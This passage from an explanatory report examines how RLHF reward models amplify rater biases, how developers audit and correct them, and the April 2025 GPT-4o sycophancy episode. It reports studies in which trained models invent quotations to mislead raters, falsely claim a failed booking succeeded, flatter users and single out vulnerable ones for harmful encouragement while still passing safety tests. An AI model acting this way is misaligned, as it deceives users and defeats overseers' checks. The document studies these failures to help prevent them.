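A reward model can have a much stronger bias than the labels it was trained on. An early example involves expressions of doubt, like those in the hedged answer about the supplement. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express certainty or doubt. They then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained on those datasets.

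Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so the labels show no preference for emphatic certainty. Phrases of doubt such as "I'm not sure" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%).

The reward model separated emphatic from hedged replies far more sharply than the raters did. The researchers had it score short replies, each built around one of 30 common phrases, to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic replies 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. If these scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would be expected to choose an emphatic reply over a hedged one 94% of the time. In the labels, raters chose hedged texts only 8% less often than emphatic ones.

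The labels and the scores both rank plain statements first and hedged ones last, but the gaps are much larger in the scores. The low score for emphatic replies is also hard to explain as learned from human preferences. When Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people which phrases they would rely on, participants relied on emphatic phrases 89% of the time, plain ones 86%, and hedged ones less than 10%.

### How a model can exaggerate its labels

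Counting phrases can hide a preference that a reward model will still learn. Suppose hedged answers are usually longer, and raters like the extra length as much as they dislike the hedging. Hedged answers would then win about half their comparisons, and a count would find no bias. But some pairs differ mainly in length and others mainly in hedging, so a reward model fitted to all of them can learn both preferences. It would then mark down a hedged reply that is no longer than its rival. (Regressions with style features try to separate such effects in votes.)

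The capital-city replies were also unlike the training data. A hedge in a long answer may cover one claim among many, but in a one-line reply to a question with a known answer, "I'm not sure" is most of the reply and suggests that the writer doesn't know. The labels put few limits on how a model scores text so different from its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested only one reward model, so their result shows that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

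Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by giving people and reward models the same matched pairs. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (covering many points in general terms instead of a few in detail).

Making a matched pair is harder than it sounds. A language model that adds jargon to an answer may also tidy its grammar or change its tone. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again. They compared the two rewrites and set the original aside, so any general polish from the rewriting should appear in both. (The appendix prints the instruction for removing agreement where the one for removing lists should be, so it is unclear exactly how they made the list pairs.)

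For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The judges were crowdworkers, except for vagueness, which three of the researchers judged because it needed technical knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 comparisons, also scored these pairs.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Lists were an exception, because both people and the reward models favoured them heavily. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on 39.4% of pairs.

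Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted ties. People could answer "tie", and the published formula counts a preference for the other version unless a majority chose the exaggerated one. Ties almost never occur with a reward model, because it rarely gives two answers the same score. If many people saw no difference between two versions, the formula would make them look more averse to jargon than they were.

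The jargon result also suggests where the bias came from. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when the answers were otherwise nearly identical, people mostly rejected the one with jargon. Answers with jargon may have won in the training data because experts' answers tend to be better, and the reward models may then have learned to score jargon itself higher. Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two answers.

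Similar averages can hide disagreement on individual pairs. In the sycophancy comparisons, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Chatbots acting as judges had a clearer bias. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

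### How few biased labels are enough

Emotional tone is not one of those five features. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence from votes, with counts of features in about 50,000 Arena comparisons. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones, and an affirmative tone appeared in 7.3% of winning answers and 6.5% of losing ones. These differences are small, but the paper's main experiment shows that a small number of labels can have a large effect.

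Researchers took a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of otherwise identical answers in which only the preferred one had this formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

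| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

The experiment's conditions were ideal for creating a bias. Each added pair isolated the formatting, the formatted answer always won, and the researchers had removed examples that might have taught the model otherwise. Real labels are less consistent. If raters choose the moving answer 57% of the time, the other 43% of those labels push the reward model the other way. Formatting is also easier for a model to detect than an emotional appeal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 500 raters who favour sad stories could corrupt a dataset of this size. But a developer can't dismiss a bias just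 because it affects under 1% of the labels.

### Why the usual checks miss the problem

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted an experiment from psychology to test whether developers could catch bad labels by asking raters to explain their choices. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and wrote justifications for some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the justification page showed the answer the worker had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice.

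Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, pointing out only 18. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" for Lucifer through the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, as specific and accurate.

The experiment is better evidence against using written reasons to check labels than against the labels themselves. In 21% of cases people defended the content of an answer they had rejected, and in another 35.5% their reasons were too vague to match either answer. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are unreliable, because the swap came after the choice and the original label could still have been sound. In about a third of cases the justification matched the answer the participant had really chosen, which suggests some memory of it. The page also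 showed only one answer, so participants could not compare the two again.

The more common check is accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose, measured on labelled pairs the developer has set aside. To test how well accuracy detects bad labels, Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of 160,800 training comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and left the test labels unchanged.

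Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Accuracy dropped to chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers fell much faster. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for one with 2 billion. Larger models might tolerate more wrong labels, but Wu did not test them.

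The reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. If raters choose an answer with probability p and a random share s of labels gets swapped, the share of labels that favour it becomes

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons. Swapping 20% of the labels reduces this to 64% and shrinks the score gap that best fits the labels from 1 to 0.57. The answer still scores higher, so a reward model with enough data would be just as accurate as before. In practice, accuracy falls a little because noisier labels are harder to learn from.

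A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because if every gap shrank in the same proportion, a developer could compensate by rescaling the reward or weakening the KL penalty. The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the predicted winner changed in about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of these changes cancelled out, with about 6% of pairs going from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels would also have changed some predictions, so the swapped labels don't account for the full 11%.

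The mistakes also did more harm in pairs with similar scores, where tone is most likely to decide the choice. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model's predicted winner changed in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps.

As the labels became less informative, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Even with 50% swapped, longer answers tended to rank higher. A reward model can therefore have a bias towards length that its labels do not contain.

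In a final test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. The more labels had been swapped, the less the picks improved on a random answer, and when half were swapped they did not improve at all. Yet each faulty model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

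Random swaps are an easy test because they don't favour any kind of answer. A bias that raters share is harder to detect, since it also affects the labels set aside for testing. Suppose one pair in ten contains a sound answer and an emotionally moving one, and raters choose the moving one 57% of the time. On those pairs, a reward model that always scores the moving answer higher will match 57% of the test labels, while one that always favours the sound answer will match 43%. If the two models do equally well on the other pairs, the biased one will be 1.4 points more accurate over the whole test, and a developer who picks the most accurate model would choose it.

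### An audit with matched pairs

Matched pairs avoid this problem because the developer knows in advance how the two answers differ. The numbers in the following audit are invented.

A developer takes 400 accurate answers to health questions and writes two versions of each, one plain and one emotional. Both versions have the same claims, hedges and links, and are about the same length. A different rater judges each pair, and the emotional version wins 58% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 63%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The log-odds of the emotional version winning are ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32.

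To judge whether the preference matters, the developer makes another 400 pairs of plain answers, in which one answer contains a factual error that an expert could identify. Raters choose the answer without the error 61% of the time, for log-odds of 0.45. The emotional appeal's log-odds were 0.32, so it offsets about 70% of an error's effect on raters' choices.

This exchange rate is much less certain than either percentage. Given the chance variation in both sets of pairs, the appeal could be worth anywhere from about a quarter of an error to one and a half errors. The rate also depends on which errors the developer plants, because raters will notice a wrong date for the moon landing more often than a wrong dose of a herbal extract.

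If the two effects add up, a sound plain answer should beat an emotional answer with an error by 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.13 in log-odds, or about 53% of the time. The developer can check this with a third set of pairs. If the sound answer wins much less often than that, the emotional language is probably also making the error harder to notice, as assertive wording seemed to do for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

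Smaller biases need more pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% with the usual 5% significance test, the developer needs

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²

or about 780 pairs. With 100 pairs, the number that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each feature, the rate would have to be about 64%. If each rater judges many pairs, the developer needs more still, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

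The developer should then score the same pairs with the reward model, which takes very little compute. The raw scores may be on a different scale from the raters' log-odds, but the ratio of the gain from emotional text to the loss from an error does not depend on the scale. If the emotional version gains 0.6 points and an error loses 0.4, the emotional appeal offsets one and a half errors, about twice as many as it did with the raters. More careful labelling might not fix that, because much of the bias arose in training.

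### Repairing a reward model with counterexamples

If an audit finds a bias, a developer can try to correct it without collecting new labels. Zhou and colleagues suggested swapping some existing labels, but warned that this could introduce new biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the favoured feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o write it into the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still labelled it as preferred. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with some ordinary comparisons added for lists and jargon.

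Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

But the repair increased disagreement on two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy less, so pushing them further in the same direction was a mistake. The developer needs human judgements on matched pairs to know which direction to correct in.

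When the researchers combined the counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the version with more jargon in just over 23% of pairs, close to the 20.9% for people. The models still chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.

A similar repair for the widow's story would be to add moving anecdotes to rejected answers. The reward model would learn that anecdotes go with losing answers, but the new pairs wouldn't teach it how large the penalty should be, so it might mark down an accurate answer for being kind. A gentler method would be to enter each of the audit's equally accurate pairs twice, with opposite labels, which would teach the model to score the two versions equally. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

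Correcting some biases can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues compared a public reward model with a later version that its developers had trained to remove several biases other than the preference for lists. The original scored the list version higher in 68.5% of pairs, and the later model did so in 84%.

### Removing the feature from the score

Zhang and colleagues found that deleting every example with the feature, which seems simpler, discarded too much data. Filtering out pairs with bold text or lists removed 57% of the dataset. The resulting reward model had almost no formatting bias, but its accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench fell by about 4 to 8 points.

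A reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, was more successful. It is trained to predict the labels from the sum of the two scores. A penalty reduces the correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, and a bonus increases that correlation for the formatting score. The formatting score then reflects the raters' liking for bold text, and the developer can discard it after training.

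The reward model scored the bold version higher in 89% of matched pairs without the correction and 50.5% with it. For the list version, the figures were 92.5% and 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved with the correction. Bold text was rare in the data, so the examples that contained it had to be grouped. Otherwise, many training batches would have had no bold words from which to calculate a correlation.

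This method needs a feature that a program can measure. Counting list items is easy, but measuring emotional appeals would require a classifier, and any appeal the classifier missed would still affect the quality score. Like the style adjustment in Arena's rankings, the penalty also treats every link between the feature and quality as a bias.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and decide how much to trust each label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then gave the label a weight of

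weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−30 × (0.40 − D)))

The weight multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a label with a weight near zero has almost no influence on training. The weight falls sharply as D rises. A label keeps about 95% of its weight when D is 0.3, half when D is 0.4, and about 5% when D is 0.5. The researchers chose the constants 30 and 0.40 for their main dataset because these values worked best on examples with known answers.

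The judge considers both the question and the rater's choice. In one puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many pick the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who picks the first option has given a useful label, and the method keeps it. When the researchers based the weights only on whether the question could trigger a bias, the benefit disappeared.

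For the main test, the researchers used a dataset of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They simulated biased raters instead of using human ones, giving each training question three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model chose the correct answer to new questions. They repeated this with other mixtures of biased and correct labels.

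| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct with equal weights | Correct with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model chose correctly 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training with three biased labels for each correct one almost eliminated correct answers. The adjusted weights raised accuracy above 42.4%.

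Three biased labels outweigh one correct label unless each biased label has less than a third of the correct label's weight. The sleep example needs less down-weighting, because only 57% of raters prefer the widow's story. The reward model would rank the hedged answer higher once each label for the story had less than about three-quarters (43/57) of the weight of each label for the hedged answer.

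But the weights can only help if the judge can detect the bias. On the 21 biases where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over equal weights. On the four where it did so less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. Developers could do this only for biases they already knew about and had labelled examples of.

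Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a poor judge. When they added random noise until the judge was right only 57% of the time, the weights still did slightly more good than harm by their measure. They recalculated the weights but did not retrain the models.

A judge can work out the right answers to the puzzles in these datasets from the questions. It can't do that for the widow's story, and the label doesn't show whether the rater believed the story or only liked its kindness. The judge could flag the missing source, but if it is drawn to agreeable text itself, as the three chatbots in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment were, it might leave the label at full weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that letting an AI system overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic. They defend it only for biases that long-running psychological experiments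 have established.

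## What trained language models did: experiments and the GPT-4o case

A rater's bias affects users only if it changes what a trained model writes. Testing this requires training a language model on human judgements and then asking people to assess its answers, ideally on questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They found a large effect, but other researchers later found faults in the training that change what the result means.

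### Judging an argument in three minutes

The main task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. For each question about a passage, a language model chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that had received the most votes from earlier readers. It also wrote an argument for its choice.

Wen and colleagues first taught Meta's Llama 2 to imitate other answers and arguments, then trained it with RLHF in two separate runs. One run used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments from an earlier study of AI debate, and the other used a general reward model fitted to Arena votes.

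Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on screen. They didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 15 minutes for the whole passage, so the judges couldn't check many of the model's claims in the time allowed.

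Raters approved more of the model's answers after training, by 6.0 percentage points when it was trained with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by about 24 points in both runs.

| Reward used in training | False positive rate, before | After | All wrong verdicts, before | After |
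|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 of the 250 in each run, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. A few gullible raters cannot explain it either, because 71% of raters made more errors after training with the task-specific reward model, and 76% did with the general one. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

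The starting model also invented evidence, but often clumsily. Some of it was nonsense, and in one argument the model switched from defending one answer to supporting the other. The trained model's inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it backed a wrong answer with a made-up quotation about economic gains of billions of dollars a year. The rater accepted the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

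Other arguments included selective quotes from the passage. For a science-fiction story about robots called Belphins, the trained model produced an argument that the Belphins were aliens, with quotes that seemed to fit. The rater wrote that the argument provided the evidence needed. Wen and colleagues drew these examples from raters' comments and did not count how often each tactic occurred.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' tests.

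Wen and colleagues also trained the model with rewards for correct answers instead of for high scores from a reward model. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled raters far less often than after ordinary RLHF. On the reading task, its arguments were generally unconvincing, because the reward did not favour good ones, and they often left raters unsure. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward, and the critics went on to examine what information the reward models had access to.

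### The missing stories

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reran the experiment's code, intending to build on it. They found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Before training, it had already chosen B 88.5% of the time. With two options, guessing like this is right about half the time, and the model's accuracy was close to 50% both before and after training.

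The critics traced the problem to what the two models could read. During RLHF, the program cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the language model. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o was a fairly reliable judge, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

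The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The researchers also left out the stories when they trained the task-specific model on people's verdicts.

A table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, so the critics' claim that the paper never mentions these limits is slightly too strong. But the table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

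The critics then reran the experiment with the general reward model. With the original setup, they reproduced the pattern in which the reward rises while accuracy slips, which they call reward hacking. They then made three changes:

- Both the language model and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, which could not take in texts of that length.
- New prompts told the language model to reason before answering. They also told the reward model that a checker marks quotations that match the story word for word, and that it should not trust any others.

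Accuracy now rose with the reward over training, from 49% to 72%. The critics conclude that the original result came largely from bugs that a developer would try to avoid, and that it is little evidence of how ordinary RLHF behaves.

They found milder faults in the programming task. The program cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They did not rerun that training, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on raters.

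The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the article from the reward model. They argued that a person with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article stands in for such a rater. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also said they had never instructed the language model to deceive or rewarded deception itself.

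The reply is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, although it exaggerates how little a rater can check. A person with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation or read one important paragraph, but the reward model could not check anything. In the two-weight model, the weight on accuracy was small for the raters and zero for the reward model. The reply is less convincing about the language model itself, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question.

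### What the dispute shows about checking

The critics also ran a version with the new language model and prompts but with the stories missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing stories clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But reward hacking did not return, so the missing stories were not enough to cause it on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the missing stories were entirely responsible for it.

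The new prompts may explain the difference. If a checker marks false quotations, even a reward model without access to the story can penalise an argument that contains them. The newer language model may also have behaved differently from Llama 2. The critics did not test these two changes separately, because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days.

This version also withheld the story from both the language model and the reward model, so it cannot show how much each omission mattered. A language model cannot learn to answer questions about a text it has not seen, whatever the reward. A better test of verifiability would give the language model the full story, hide the story from the reward model, and ask people to judge the arguments. Neither team reports running such a test.

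The critics did not repeat the human study either. Their definition of reward hacking could miss the effect that the original team measured in people, because a model might become more convincing even if its accuracy stays at 50%. The original experiment is therefore still evidence that training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive to hurried readers when the model cannot find the right answer and its reward depends only on plausibility. It is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when both models have the information they need.

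Which of these situations is more relevant depends on the claim. In the sleep example, a developer could give the reward model the review that the hedged answer cites, much as the critics supplied the full stories. No document exists for checking claims like the widow's about her week on the capsules, so the reward model always has to score them without one.

### Training for warmth without preference labels

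A model can also become less accurate without any reward for persuasion. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to write more warmly. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, describes the method. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot messages from real conversations in the voice of a close and supportive friend, with instructions to preserve every fact. The five models then learned to imitate the rewrites.

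The researchers compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often. The gap changed when the user's message revealed something personal or stated a wrong belief.

| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
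|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between rows may mean little. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the largest average increase on any of the four sets of questions in their original form was 8.6 points, on the medical questions.

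Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, which were direct and unemotional. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

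This training used no preference labels or reward model. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the original models might have linked warmth with error because of RLHF, if raters tended to reward warmth over accuracy. Another possible reason is that people soften hard truths when they want to be kind, and language models learn from what people write.

The experiment suggests that raters who reward warmth could make a model more likely to agree with false beliefs, even if they never choose a false answer over a true one. But preference training can also correct errors that raters notice, which training a model only to imitate warm text does not do, so the size of the effect in RLHF could be quite different.

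The side effects may also depend on the training examples. In ordinary conversations, warm replies usually go to people the writer agrees with. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote the user's messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. They report that, in experiments on four models, training on these pairs reduced jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into producing harmful text.

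They also report that ordinary warmth training makes jailbreaks easier, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Jailbreaks and factual errors are separate problems, so the new examples might not improve accuracy. But Isley and colleagues got a similar benefit by having models reach a verdict before softening its wording. Both results suggest a model can be warm without becoming more compliant.

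### Ratings from users

The critics of the reading experiment accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers. They say this has already happened in products, but because of users' ratings, which they consider importantly different from paid raters' labels.

A paid rater usually follows written instructions and compares two answers to someone else's question. A user who clicks thumbs-up usually has no instructions and no second answer to compare. She may know things a paid rater cannot, such as whether a recipe worked or whether the advice suited her circumstances. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that when an answer confirms a mistaken belief, the user is also more likely than a paid rater to share that belief. Arena votes fall between the two, because visitors ask their own questions but compare two answers.

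User ratings are useful to developers because they cost nothing, keep arriving after a product's release, and measure whether customers are satisfied. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong with training on them in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Micah Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.) They trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The Bradley–Terry model needs pairs of replies, and these ratings were of single replies, so they used a method that makes well-rated replies more probable and badly rated ones less so.

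The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, or a comment on politics. Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost all cases, apart from some of the advice on risky decisions. Within a few rounds of training, it began encouraging harmful habits that users wanted to keep and leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

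In the booking conversations, the booking software failed, but users could not see this. They gave poor ratings when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. This resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory, but here a language model learned the behaviour through trial and error.

Williams and colleagues designed most of these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and acknowledge that the ratings do not represent real users in general. They therefore ran a version of the emotional-support conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

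Averaging over many users offers little protection in this case. If harmful encouragement earns one point with the 2% of users and loses one point with the other 98%, a model that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per conversation on average, so training would discourage it. A model that encourages only the 2% gains 0.02 points on average, so training would reinforce this behavior.

The simulation made vulnerable users easier to identify than they would be in practice. The researchers wrote the background descriptions to suggest that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real users rarely describe themselves so clearly. But real chatbots have access to long conversations and sometimes to earlier ones, which may contain similar hints.

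Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

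### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it as endorsing harmful ideas.

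By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second statement, on 2 May, said that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

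One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards them. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

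A small change in the weights can have this effect when a company adds several rewards together. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main reward but two points higher on the user-rating reward. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 while the individual scores stay the same, it scores 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, the odds of writing the flattering answer would rise from about one-fiftieth of their starting value to about seven times that value.

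The case is good evidence that users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new reward. It is also unclear from OpenAI's two statements whether the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training before the update. In the earlier statement, it described them as part of how it teaches its models, but in the later one it described the reward based on them as an addition.

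Most of OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy. Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different people, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the checks that could affect a launch tested for it, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

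The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery during training, a model that flatters them will also do well in a test based on their ratings. Labels set aside for testing a reward model have the same weakness when raters share a bias. The expert testers were more useful here because they judged the model by a different standard.

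OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It said that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates, and it planned an optional trial phase for some releases. It also said it would change how it collects feedback for training to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

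### Later use of users' reactions

About five weeks after OpenAI's second statement on GPT-4o, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Meta, described a way to train models on what users like, called reinforcement learning from user feedback. They trained a reward model to predict users' "Love" reactions to a chatbot's answers. They argue that expert raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities, but acknowledge that users' reactions are sparse, often just yes or no, and occasionally hostile.

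Han and colleagues have a point about guidelines, since a paid rater who follows them may mark down a brief, casual answer that gave the user exactly what she needed. But a user's immediate reaction is a better guide to some answers than to others. Someone who asked for a birthday message knows at once whether she likes it, while someone who asked about the sleep supplement might love the widow's story that evening, before she can know whether the capsules will help her. A rating two weeks later would at least reflect how she had slept, although she might have slept better for other reasons.

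## Labelling protocols that give raters time, sources and narrower questions

Users who tap a heart or a thumb follow no rules, but a developer that hires raters can decide what they look for, what they look up and how long they take. Such rules might weaken the effect of emotional stories on labels. Developers have published several sets of rules but have rarely tested one against another, so many of the steps below are proposals with only indirect support.

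### What developers have told raters

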